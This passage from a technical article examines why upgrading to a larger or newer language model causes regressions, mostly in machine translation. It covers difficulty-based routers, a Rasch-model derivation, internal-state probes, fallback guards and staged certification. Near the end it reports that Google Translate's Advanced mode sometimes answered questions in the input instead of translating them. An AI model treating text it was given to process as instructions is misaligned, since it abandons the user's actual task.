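5. Record a serious regression if the larger model's translation has a major error and the smaller model's has none. If both have major errors, compare the likely consequences.
6. Repeat the check on a random sample of sentences with names or abbreviations where the score rose or barely changed. Otherwise the wrong names that the metric overlooks will stay hidden.

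The fourth step is worth the effort. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed error marks on Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations. Even when reviewing their own work, they added 30% to 41% more error marks and deleted only about 10% of the old ones. When the researchers planted false error marks, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in the Chinese-to-English set and 25% in the English-to-German set. The second person should therefore question the existing marks as well as look for missed errors.

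In the second step, the checker would read the article under the jail headline, which would probably show whether "WA" means Washington. If it does, the larger model's translation has a major error and the smaller model's has at most a minor one, so the 10.10-point loss is a serious regression. For the Chinese sentence, the checker would need to know who is speaking and why. In casual conversation, "I like to speak my mind" would probably count as a minor error, and the 36.33-point loss would be removed from the list.

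## Why the difficulty of an input does not reveal the bad cases

Checking a regression by hand requires a finished translation from each model. A router has to choose a model before either translation exists, so it needs a warning sign in the request itself, usually the request's difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) lists routing by difficulty as one of six main approaches. Easy requests go to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. Developers estimate difficulty from a text's length, rare words or sentence structure, train a classifier to predict it, or ask a language model to judge it.

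The translation study suggests that a service can't avoid the larger model's worst errors by steering requests of a particular difficulty away from it, because those errors aren't concentrated at any one level of difficulty.

### Higher gains without fewer severe losses

Luo and colleagues compared nine routers with random choice. Each router picks its 30% of the sentences by a different score.

The length router counts words. The rarity router averages the rarity of the rarest 30% of words in a sentence. The entropy router measures the small model's uncertainty about the first token of its translation. Two more routers, sentinel-src-24 and sentinel-src-25, are difficulty estimators from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) that predict translation quality from the source text alone. The other four routers predict either the small model's score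 or the gain. Two of them use a separate text model called XLM-R, and two use the small model's internal state.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 30% of sentences with the highest actual gains each router found.

| Router | Ranks sentences by | Average gain, in points | Best 30% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 5.83 | 30.0% |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the first token | 7.45 | 37.3% |
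| Rarity | Uncommon words | 7.56 | 38.4% |
| Length | Number of words | 9.35 | 46.4% |
| XLM-R-Q | Small model's predicted score | 10.27 | 50.2% |
| sentinel-src-25 | Difficulty | 10.61 | 51.6% |
| XLM-R-Δ | Predicted gain | 11.02 | 53.6% |
| sentinel-src-24 | Difficulty | 11.27 | 55.0% |
| RouteLMT-Q | Small model's predicted score | 11.77 | 56.0% |
| RouteLMT | Predicted gain | 12.13 | 57.3% |

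Every router had a higher average gain than random choice, and RouteLMT doubled random choice's gain. But with most of the routers, roughly 8% to 9% of the sentences sent to the larger model had severe losses, compared with 7.10% under random choice. RouteLMT's rate was 8.19%, about 1.1 points higher than random choice. With about 4,040 sentences in each sample, that difference is near the limit of what chance could produce, so the routers may not have increased the rate of severe losses, but they did not reduce it.

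Routing still causes fewer severe losses than full replacement, because most requests never reach the larger model. With RouteLMT sending 30% of requests to the larger model, about 2.5% of all requests would have a severe loss, compared with 7.1% if the larger model translated everything. But choosing the 30% at random would do slightly better, at 2.1%. RouteLMT's selection contained 57% of the sentences with the highest gains but also about 35% of all the severe losses, while a random selection would contain 30% of each.

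The average gain doubled without reducing severe losses, so the gains must have become more spread out. Suppose they followed a bell curve. When sentences are chosen at random, the mean gain is 5.83 and 7.10% of gains are −5 or lower, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Raising the mean to 12.13 with the same spread would leave only about 1% of sentences with severe losses. The observed rate of 8.19% requires a standard deviation of about 12.3. Real gains don't follow a bell curve this neatly, so these figures are approximate. The routers evidently chose sentences on which the two models' scores differ a lot in either direction. This fits the study's finding that the learned routers chose far fewer sentences on which the models tied.

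Luo and colleagues suggest that the rare errors that cause many severe losses have little to do with what makes a sentence hard for the small model. The jail headline and the Chinese sentence about saying whatever one likes fit this explanation, since the small model scored fairly well on both. The Chinese sentence is also short and uses common words.

But if severe losses were unrelated to difficulty, every router should have about the same rate of them as random choice. The routers' rates are slightly higher, which suggests that some losses are more common on the same sentences where gains are more common.

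### Why gains and losses occur on the same inputs

A simple model from educational testing shows how this can happen. In the Rasch model, each test taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty d, measured on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ − d), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

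*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a choice between two language models. If the stronger model has ability θ1 and the weaker one θ2, the stronger model's advantage on a question of difficulty d is σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d). This advantage is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities. It shrinks on very easy questions, where both models succeed, and on very hard ones, where both fail.

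That advantage is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two. The following derivation does, and it does not come from their paper or any other source. It assumes that the two models' outcomes are independent once the difficulty is fixed, so that on questions of equal difficulty, one model's success makes the other's no more or less likely. Then

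positive flips = σ(θ1 − d) × [1 − σ(θ2 − d)]

negative flips = σ(θ2 − d) × [1 − σ(θ1 − d)]

Because σ(t) ÷ [1 − σ(t)] = e^t, dividing the first line by the second gives

positive flips ÷ negative flips = e^(θ1 − d) ÷ e^(θ2 − d) = e^(θ1 − θ2)

If the two models' abilities differ by 2, there are about 7.4 positive flips for every negative flip at every level of difficulty, because difficulty cancels out of the ratio.

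The two rates also peak at the same difficulty. The derivative of the logarithm of the negative flip rate with respect to d is σ(θ1 − d) + σ(θ2 − d) − 1. This is zero when the two models' chances of success add up to 1, at d = (θ1 + θ2) ÷ 2. The positive flip rate is a fixed multiple of the negative flip rate, so it peaks there too. The table shows the results when the models' abilities differ by 2.

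| Difficulty, relative to the midpoint | Smaller model right | Larger model right | Positive flips | Negative flips | Share of smaller model's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units easier | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 2 units easier | 73.1% | 95.3% | 25.6% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Midpoint | 26.9% | 73.1% | 53.4% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 2 units harder | 4.7% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
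| 4 units harder | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 95.3% |

A router designed to find gains will choose questions near the midpoint, where positive and negative flips are both about twice as common as they are two units away. Under these assumptions, even a perfect measure of difficulty can't identify inputs with many gains and few losses. It can show where the two models are likely to differ, but about 12% of those differences will favor the smaller model at every level of difficulty.

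The translation results only partly match this. If severe losses behaved like the negative flips in the table, they would have roughly doubled along with the average gain, but with RouteLMT they rose by only about 15%. The comparison is also loose because translation quality is a score, not a pass or fail. Most likely, some severe losses depend on difficulty, as in the derivation, while others occur at about the same rate on easy and hard sentences, as Luo and colleagues propose.

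### How real models differ from the derivation

The independence assumption is probably too strong. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes even on questions of equal difficulty. These shared mistakes lower both flip rates by the same amount. If they lowered each rate by 3 percentage points at the midpoint, positive flips would fall from 53.4% to 50.4% and negative flips from 7.2% to 4.2%, and the ratio of positive to negative flips would rise from about 7 to 12. If the overlap were greater at some difficulties than at others, the ratio would vary, and difficulty would help a little in telling losses from gains.

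The Rasch model also gives the larger model a higher probability of answering each question correctly, so every negative flip has to be random. The repeated tests by Xu and Wu contradict this, since newer models with higher average scores still did reliably worse on some tasks. If a larger translator always turns "WA" into Western Australia, the headline is in effect easier for the smaller model, and a single difficulty score can't represent that.

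Wang and colleagues looked for differences of this kind among 26 language models. They extended the Rasch model with up to eight hidden features, so that each language model could be better or worse at certain types of question regardless of difficulty. The average prediction error fell only from 0.27 to 0.24 on a standard measure of fit. They conclude that such specialization is too weak for a router to exploit.

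This is good evidence that broad differences, such as one model being better at law and another at physics, matter little among these models, but it is weak evidence about rare errors. An average over all questions barely changes when a few go wrong, and eight features can't represent what every abbreviation might stand for. The Rasch model's good fit is also weak evidence about rare errors, because Wang and colleagues checked it by grouping questions into ten bands of difficulty and comparing predicted with actual pass rates, which doesn't show whether the predictions were right for individual questions.

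In translation, different models may not even find the same texts hard. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty separately for each translator and target language, as the quality score that translator gets on it. They used human ratings from a 2024 competition to measure how much translators agreed on which texts were hard. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was only 0.15 to 0.22 between pairs of machine translators and 0.11 to 0.14 between machine and human translators.

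An estimator that gives each text a single difficulty score, regardless of translator or target language, could therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.224 with the actual ratings. The sentinel-src-24 estimator reached 0.182 and text length reached 0.121, while word rarity did no better than guessing. GPT-4o's judgments of difficulty did worse than text length. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human ratings, because XCOMET reached only 0.221 even when it scored the actual translations. But sentinel-src-24 already reaches about four-fifths of the limit, so a better estimator of the same kind could not improve much.

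### Predicting negative flips between versions

Sheng and Lu tested in August 2026 whether difficulty predicts which inputs will regress. They studied six updates between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results apply to replacing a model with a newer version rather than a larger one. Five of the updates are between successive models of broadly similar ability, while the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a much bigger improvement. The tests were two multiple-choice exams and two sets each of mathematics and programming problems.

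Sheng and Lu measured difficulty by the old model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the option it chose. For a written answer, it is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. They then calculated an AUROC using only the questions the old model had answered correctly. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a random negative flip had lower confidence than a random answer that stayed correct.

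| Test | Type | Five ordinary updates | Llama 2 to Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 0.74–0.84 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 0.65–0.75 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.54–0.68 | 0.58 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.55–0.70 | 0.62 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.44–0.64 | 0.60 |
| MBPP | Programming | 0.48–0.70 | 0.41 |

Low confidence from the old model was a useful warning on multiple-choice questions but a weak one on mathematics. On HumanEval, it was close to guessing for four of the five ordinary updates. Results on MBPP were more mixed, with three updates near 0.7. The programming results are uncertain because HumanEval had few negative flips per update. For the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, and the new model was more likely to fail questions that the old one had answered correctly with high confidence.

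Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it covers most of what determines whether the answer is right. A program can be fluent and probable throughout and still fail because of one line. Translation is more like programming, because a model could be confident about nearly every word of the jail headline and still name the wrong state.

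#### Comparing the two models' outputs

Another approach is to measure how much the update changed the model's behavior on an input, on the theory that bigger changes bring more regressions. Sheng and Lu tested several such measures.

- For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities that the old and new models gave to each option.
- For written answers, they had both models score the same finished text and compared how probable each model found it. They call the difference likelihood drift.
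- They also compared the two models' predictions for each next token in that text, using the 50 likeliest tokens.
- Where the two models had internal states of the same size, they measured the distance between those states.

These signals cost more than a difficulty score. Most of them need a finished answer, and all of them require running both models.

A signal can look useful only because it repeats information already in the new model's confidence. To rule this out, Sheng and Lu trained a simple statistical predictor on that confidence alone, then retrained it with one other signal added and measured the change in AUROC on questions held out from training.

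On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 at detecting regressions. Comparing the two models' option probabilities raised the score by 0.13 to 0.18, but part of that gain comes from the test's design. The old model answered all of these questions correctly, so any changed answer was a regression, and a measure of how far the probabilities moved naturally detects changed answers. Sheng and Lu therefore report this signal separately.

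Likelihood drift helped more on the harder tests. When both models scored the new model's answer, drift raised the AUROC on MATH by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five ordinary updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On MBPP, it raised the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.103 for four updates and lowered it slightly for one. The change varied widely on HumanEval, from −0.112 to +0.215, probably because there were few flips. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single signal, and no signal was best for every task and update.

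#### What changes without an answer key

All of these figures cover only the questions the old model got right, and a live service can't apply that filter because no one has marked the old model's answers. When Sheng and Lu repeated the analysis on all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 for the new model's confidence and from 0.74–0.84 to 0.53–0.59 for the old model's.

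Even those lower figures may be too high. No signal in the full results has an AUROC below 0.5, and some signals that scored below 0.5 in the first analysis appear there the same distance above it. Sheng and Lu seem to have reversed a signal whenever that improved its score, so a result slightly above 0.5 could be chance.

The Rasch table shows why the fall is so large. Its last column gives the share of the smaller model's correct answers that the larger model gets wrong, which rises steadily with difficulty, from 0.7% to 95.3%. But the smaller model gets few hard questions right, so few of them can become negative flips. As a share of all questions, negative flips therefore rise until the midpoint of the difficulty range and then fall, so a ranking from easy to hard puts the questions most likely to flip in the middle, not at either end.

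The new model's confidence has a similar problem. In the Qwen update on MMLU-Pro, only about 22% of the new model's wrong answers were negative flips, and the old model had missed the rest too. Even a perfect detector of the new model's errors would therefore mostly flag questions where going back to the old model wouldn't help.

If this explanation is correct, the filter should matter less when the old model was nearly always right. The GSM8K results support this. Qwen2.5 solved about 91% of those problems, and removing the filter lowered the AUROC for the new model's confidence only from 0.76 to 0.74. The older Mistral model solved about 42%, and removing the filter lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62.

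Likelihood drift still performed well in some cases. On HumanEval, its score fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but it fell from 0.64 to 0.52 for the Gemma update. A service would have to test a signal on its own tasks and pair of models before relying on it.

### How commercial routers use difficulty

The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers, including those from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, in 14 settings. The researchers sent each router 800 questions, recorded which model it chose, and then ran that model themselves. The questions ranged from school mathematics to office work and a very hard expert exam. They compared each router with one that spent the same amount but chose at random between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and an expensive one, Claude Opus 5.

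Every commercial router was less accurate than random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and only one was within the margin of error. That router had an advantage because it could use the researchers' own training questions. Part of the gap came from the choice of models, since some routers didn't offer Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the researchers compared each router with a random choice among the models it offered, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error.

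The routers' choices of model were also only weakly related to difficulty. Wang and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as the share of their 26 models that failed it, and checked whether harder questions went to stronger models. The correlations ranged from −0.16 to +0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Relying more on difficulty would not necessarily have helped. In one experiment, the researchers used a much weaker cheap model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent one-fifth of the questions to Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent the second-hardest fifth than when they sent the hardest. The Rasch model predicts this if the hardest questions are well past the midpoint, where both models usually fail. A router that was given each question's exact difficulty and always sent the hardest ones to Opus 5 did worse than random choice at the same cost, by 1.9 to 6.4 points depending on the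 budget. The hardest questions also tended to need the longest answers, so the same money covered fewer of them.

Difficulty worked much better in the translation study, where sentinel-src-24 nearly doubled the average gain. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues limited the number of requests rather than spending, so long sentences were not penalized. The difficulty of a hard sentence in an ordinary test set may also fall about midway between the two translators' abilities, whereas a hard question on an expert exam can be too hard for every model.

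The router study was written entirely by employees of one company, Fastino Labs, who built their own router for it. A company may have an interest in showing that other companies' products perform badly. But they also report that their own router did no better than random choice, trailing it by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which makes the finding more credible. A bigger limitation is that they measured accuracy, not regressions. They also collected only one answer from each model to each question, so they couldn't separate a model's real weaknesses from bad luck. Their results show that difficulty can be a poor guide to where a stronger model will help, but they don't measure how often a stronger model does harm.

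### What a model's internal state can reveal

The best evidence that failures are predictable comes from studies of a model's internal state before it answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A linear probe is a simple formula that calculates a prediction from the numbers inside a model, in this case after it has read the question.

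The probes worked well in many settings. On mathematics, their AUROCs for three small Qwen models ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, most of them well above those from question length alone. On programming problems, they reached about 0.9 for two small coding models. The probes also detected something different from how hard people find a problem. Using competition problems that thousands of students had attempted, the researchers showed that a model's internal state contains separate information about human difficulty and about the model's own chance of success. The information about the model's own chance predicted its failures better.

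The researchers then built a router that used a separate probe for each of five model configurations. On the MATH problems, it matched the accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 70% lower cost. The baselines differed from those in the commercial router study, which may explain why the two results appear to contradict each other. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their router with one that chose evenly at random among all five configurations, which is much easier to beat than a random choice between two well-selected models.

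The probes were also tested on the kinds of problem they were trained on, and the researchers did not check whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on programming. Wang and colleagues did run a similar test. Their best predictor of difficulty, which used the internal state of a 27-billion-parameter model, had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty on the types of task it was trained on and 0.12 on new types. Within a single source of questions, the correlation fell less, from 0.39 to 0.28. Much of what the predictor had learned was therefore which sources are hard on average.

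The signal can also weaken as models improve. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b reason for longer, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, so the information may still be present but harder to extract.

These probes are limited for upgrades mainly because each predicts whether one model will fail, while a regression requires the larger model to fail where the smaller one succeeds. A service could use a probe for each model and multiply the smaller model's chance of success by the larger model's chance of failure. If the probes detected only difficulty, this would give the negative flip column of the Rasch table, which never exceeds 7.2%. To predict regressions better than that, the larger model's probe would have to detect whatever causes the particular mistake.

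RouteLMT is a kind of probe, since it uses the smaller translator's internal state to predict the gain. It found more of the large gains than any other router, yet its severe-loss rate was no lower. This may be because it reads the wrong model. The smaller translator's internal state may show that the model can't expand the abbreviation "WA", but it would not obviously show which expansion the larger translator will choose. A probe on the larger translator might detect that, and reading a request takes much less compute than translating it. None of these studies tried such a probe on severe losses.

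## Catching the bad cases and falling back to the old model

The difficulty of a request doesn't predict a severe loss well, but a service can also check the larger model's translation before sending it. If the request looks risky, the service returns the smaller model's translation instead, which is known as a fallback. Luo and colleagues tested a simple check of this kind and cut the rate of severe losses by almost a third. But their check probably relied on human translations of the test sentences, which a live service doesn't have.

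### A guard on the smaller model's translation

Luo and colleagues call the check a guard and combine it with their router, RouteLMT.

1. RouteLMT predicts how much each sentence would gain from the larger model and ranks the sentences from highest to lowest.
2. The guard judges the quality of the smaller model's translation and holds back sentences where it is already good.
3. The larger model translates the highest-ranked sentences that remain, up to the usual 30% of the total.

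They tried two ways of judging translation quality. One predicts it from the smaller model's internal state before that model writes anything. The other scores the smaller model's finished translation.

| How the 30% were chosen | Severe losses | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.10% | 5.83 |
| Predicted gain | 8.19% | 12.13 |
| Predicted gain and predicted quality | 8.19% | 12.24 |
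| Predicted gain and scored translation | 5.69% | 16.73 |

Predicted quality made no difference to severe losses. The quality predictor uses the same internal state as the gain predictor, so it adds little information. Scoring the actual translation reduced severe losses from about 331 of the 4,040 selected sentences to about 230, or from 2.5% to 1.7% of all requests.

The guard checks only the smaller model's translation, so it can't detect that the larger model has turned "WA" into Western Australia. It works because when the smaller model's translation is already good, the larger model can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse. In the study's two examples of large improvements, the smaller model's translations scored 72.86 and 74.59. In the two examples of severe losses, they scored 83.60 and 93.52. Any cutoff between 74.59 and 83.60 would have kept both improvements and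 prevented both losses. But if the smaller model's translation is poor and the larger model's is even worse, the guard still lets the larger model's translation reach the customer.

#### Whether the guard used human references

The guard's scorer very probably used human references, although Luo and colleagues don't name it. The average gain with the scored translations, 16.73 points, is exactly what they report for a baseline they call the quality oracle. The oracle scores each of the smaller model's translations against a human reference and sends the 30% with the lowest scores to the larger model. A scorer that worked without references would have picked a somewhat different set of sentences, and the two averages would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place.

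The match also suggests that predicted gain contributed nothing to the better result. Luo and colleagues set the guard's threshold at the 30% quantile. If only the worst-translated 30% of sentences pass, and the budget is also 30%, those sentences all go to the larger model, whatever their ranking. This doesn't explain the result for the guard based on predicted quality, which gained 12.24 points. It should have matched the 11.77 points gained by the router that ranks sentences by predicted quality alone. The paper describes the guards too briefly to explain the difference.

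The 5.69% is therefore best treated as an upper bound on what this kind of guard can achieve. A live service would have to use reference-free quality estimation, which makes more mistakes. The reported average gain is also inflated because the same score is used both to choose the sentences and to measure the gain. If XCOMET underrates one of the smaller model's translations by 10 points, the guard is more likely to select that sentence, and the gain then looks 10 points larger than it is.

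There is some evidence that quality estimation can work here. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by António Farinhas and others, which found that a service can match a larger model's quality by sending it only the translations that quality estimation scores poorly, a fraction of all requests. That result is about overall quality, so it doesn't show how many severe losses would remain. The approach also takes more computation than routing in advance, because the smaller model has to translate a sentence before the translation can be scored. XCOMET-XXL has more parameters than the larger translator, although scoring a finished text is quicker than writing one.

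A stricter guard would score both translations and return the better one. This would remove only the severe losses that the scorer detects, and XCOMET often misses wrong names.

### Sending a tenth of the requests back

Sheng and Lu tested fallback in the other direction, where the new model handles requests by default and the service sends the 10% that look riskiest back to the old one. They ranked requests by risk using signals that compare the two models, such as likelihood drift, and tried this on three combinations of upgrade and test.

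The table shows the results as numbers of problems. The counts of repaired flips come from the published percentages, and the counts of lost successes are those needed to produce the published change in accuracy.

| Upgrade and test | Problems sent back | Negative flips repaired | New successes lost | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K (mathematics) | 132 | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 |
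| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP (programming) | 50 | 8 of 26 | about 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval (programming) | 16 | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 |

In every case, the signal found negative flips about three times as often as random selection would have. But fallback raised accuracy only for the Gemma upgrade, by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. It changed the result on seven problems, fixing five and breaking two. If it were equally likely to help or hurt on each of the seven, it would fix at least five about 23% of the time. The signal does seem to be informative, since sending back 16 problems at random would have fixed fewer than two and broken between four and five. But the gain is too small to establish that fallback raises accuracy.

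The best signal also varied. On GSM8K, the new model's confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 flips, while comparing the two models would have caught 12. For the Gemma upgrade, the new model's confidence would have caught none. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results and acknowledge that a real service would have to choose one beforehand.

### When going back pays

Sending a request back helps if the new model made it worse, does harm if the new model made it better, and changes nothing if both models are right or both are wrong. Fallback therefore raises accuracy only if

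regressions caught > improvements caught

An upgrade that raises the average has more improvements than regressions, so a signal that picks both at the same rate will do harm. Dividing each side by the totals gives the condition that a signal has to meet:

share of regressions caught ÷ share of improvements caught > total improvements ÷ total regressions

The Qwen upgrade produced about 166 improvements and 45 regressions on GSM8K, so to break even, the signal had to flag regressions at 3.7 times the rate it flagged improvements. The actual ratio was 2.8. On MBPP, the required and actual ratios were both about 1.4, so the service broke even. On HumanEval, the required ratio was 2.8 and the actual ratio was 6.9, but the 6.9 is based on only two lost successes.

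This condition is harder to meet when the upgrade is better. In their relevance-grading study, Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 6.7% for replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and 21.8% for switching back. Sending every request back to Llama 3 would therefore lose far more correct judgments than it restored.

The condition is easier to meet if a new error matters more than a new success, as it did for the doctor who had learned when to trust her software. If each repaired regression has weight w, the GSM8K comparison becomes 12w against 16, and fallback is worthwhile when w is above 1.33. Users would only have to dislike losing a correct answer a third more than they like gaining one.

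Translation needs a version that uses the size of each gain. Suppose a severe loss costs 14 points on average, as in the invented library notice. Since 7.1% of sentences have severe losses and the overall average gain is 5.83, the other sentences must gain about 7.3 points on average. If a check flags a sentence that has a severe loss with probability p, going back is worthwhile when

14p > 7.3(1 − p)

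which gives p above 34%. About one flag in three would have to be a real severe loss, nearly five times the rate among all sentences. If users consider each lost point twice as important as a gained one, 21% is enough. The required rate also falls if the false alarms are mostly on sentences that both models translate equally well, since going back then costs almost nothing.

### Keeping the old model until the new one passes

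A service can also apply fallback to the whole upgrade, keeping the old model until tests show that the new one is safe. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a procedure for this. The developer divides the inputs into groups, such as languages or types of customer, and decides how large a drop in average quality to tolerate in each. The new model replaces the old one only if there is good evidence that it stays within the limit in every group.

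Requiring evidence of safety before release is stricter than the common practice of releasing a model unless tests reveal a significant drop. Suppose a group's true average drop is 20 points, the limit is 5, and a small test has a standard error of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the common rule would release this model 56% of the time, while the stricter rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Smaller tests are less likely to detect real harm, so they make the common rule easier to pass.

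In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 examples each, the common rule allowed the release of a harmful model in 99.7% of trials, and the stricter rule did so in 2.6%. The harm was only slightly over the limit, so most of those releases would have done little damage. Another simulation shows the risk of choosing a signal or threshold after seeing the results. Testing 100 harmful models on the same data and accepting any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of models tested reduced this to 3.0%.

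The strict rule needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 7,200 test examples as sufficient for an 80% chance of passing, assuming a single group, two equally good models and a limit of 5 points out of 100. That is more than twice as many sentences as the translation study had in each direction, although less cautious formulas need fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public collection of handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old model every time because the tests were too small. They say their results don't establish a benefit for translation upgrades.

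Checking the average for a group such as "headlines with abbreviations" could reveal a problem that the overall average hides. But the guarantee covers only the group's average, not individual translations, so some readers could still see a headline that names the wrong state.

### Checking names and meaning

A check for one kind of error may produce fewer false alarms than a general quality score. For wrong entity resolution, a program can list the names and abbreviations in the source and compare how the two models translated each one. The program can detect that only the larger model wrote out "WA" in the jail headline, even with no information about which state is correct.

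This check flags correct expansions as well as wrong ones. If 80% of the flagged expansions are correct, always returning the smaller model's output for them loses four good expansions for every wrong one it removes. The program needs a way to tell which flagged expansions are wrong.

The best evidence on catching bad cases comes from Lee and colleagues' name-translation system, in which GPT-4o checked its own translations. It graded each one, with 5 points for the names and 5 for everything else, and revised it until the grade was perfect or it had made two revisions. The check added less than 2 points in every language, and each round required two more calls to the model.

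Most of the system's improvement had already come from supplying the correct names from a database, so the check had few errors left to fix. The grading prompt also contained the correct name, so the experiment shows that a model can compare a translation with a known answer, which is much easier than deciding whether "WA" means Washington. Even with a database entry for each possible meaning, the model would still need something in the text to choose between them.

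When nothing in the text settles what an abbreviation means, the simplest rule is to keep it. A service could give the model the surrounding text, ask what the letters might stand for and which words rule out the alternatives, and expand the abbreviation only if one meaning remains. With the headline alone, both states would remain possible, so "WA" would stay. With the whole article, the name of a county or city would probably settle it. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested this rule. The model might justify its first guess with weak evidence, since models often choose the familiar meaning of a name even when a question points to another.

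A program could also restore the abbreviation "WA" in the larger model's headline and keep the rest of its translation, including the more compact second sentence. Returning the smaller model's output instead would fix the error but lose whatever the larger model did better.

#### Testing whether two sentences mean the same

Meaning drift needs a different check, because "I like to speak my mind" contains no name to compare. A faithful translation and its source should entail each other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. Someone who likes to say whatever they want may enjoy telling lies, so the source doesn't entail that they like to speak their mind, and a check for entailment in both directions would flag the paraphrase.

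The test has to run in both directions. The invented example about the manager shows why:

| Source | Rewording | Source entails rewording | Rewording entails source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the staff support the plan. | The staff are behind the plan. | No | Yes |
| The board forced the manager to resign. | The manager stepped down. | Yes | No |
| On this ward, no news is not good news. | On this ward, no news is good news. | No | No |

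If "The board forced the manager to resign" is reworded as "The manager stepped down," a test of whether the source implies the rewording will pass. Only the reverse test, whether the rewording implies the source, detects that the board was left out.

A strict version of this test would reject many acceptable translations. The human reference for the Chinese sentence, "I can say whatever I want", would fail because it adds "can" and loses "like". Idioms would probably cause false alarms too, since "stepping on people" and "climbing up by treading on them" match poorly when taken literally. Comparing how badly each model's translation fails would help, because a problem that both translations share can't explain a regression.

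The test is also poorly suited to the jail headline. "Bring back oversight for WA's jails" is a demand, which is neither true nor false, so a program would first have to turn it into a statement. It would then have to interpret "WA" and could make the same mistake as the translator. A service would need separate checks for names and for meaning. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Sheng and Lu measured how many severe losses an entailment test would catch, or whether one flag in three would be correct.

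### Google Translate's two modes

Google Translate changed models while letting users return to the old one. In December 2025, Yao (2025) announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that the service would use Google's Gemini models to improve translations of idioms, slang and local expressions. The rollout began in the United States and India, covering translation between English and nearly 20 languages. In one example, Google Translate turned "stole my thunder" into a Spanish phrase about stealing the limelight, where a word-for-word version would have been meaningless to most readers.

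Google Translate's model picker let users choose between an "Advanced" mode for complex translations and a "Fast" mode for quick ones, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*. Advanced was the default, but it was available only for text and only in some languages.

Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (February 2026) reported that Advanced mode sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it. The likely cause is that Advanced mode uses a language model trained to follow instructions, which can treat the text it should translate as a request. The problem seemed to affect only certain languages, and Google had not commented publicly. Users could avoid the problem by switching to the older mode, by then called Classic.

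Like wrong names and loose paraphrases, this error comes from an ability that also makes the new model better. A model that interprets what people mean can handle "stole my thunder", but it can also treat a question as addressed to itself. A few reports on social media don't show how often this happened or whether other translations also got worse.

The switch back to the old mode helps only users who notice an error. Someone who pastes in a question and gets an answer instead of a translation will probably see the problem. Someone who can't read Chinese won't notice that a translated headline names the wrong state, and the Chinese reader who receives it may never see the original. Leaving the choice to users therefore works best for obvious errors and worst for the two kinds Luo and colleagues describe.

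Google later added a feature that could help with paraphrases. It offers alternative translations for idioms and colloquial phrases, with advice on when to use each (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*). A user who saw both "I like to speak my mind" and "I like to say whatever I want" could choose between them.

The old mode was still available in September 2026, when 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, reported that the Android app in Japan let users switch between Advanced and Classic. DeepL, a competing translation service, also lets paying users choose between its classic and next-generation models for some language pairs. Both companies evidently think an older translator is worth keeping for a while, though cost and speed may be part of the reason.

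### Training the new model to keep old successes

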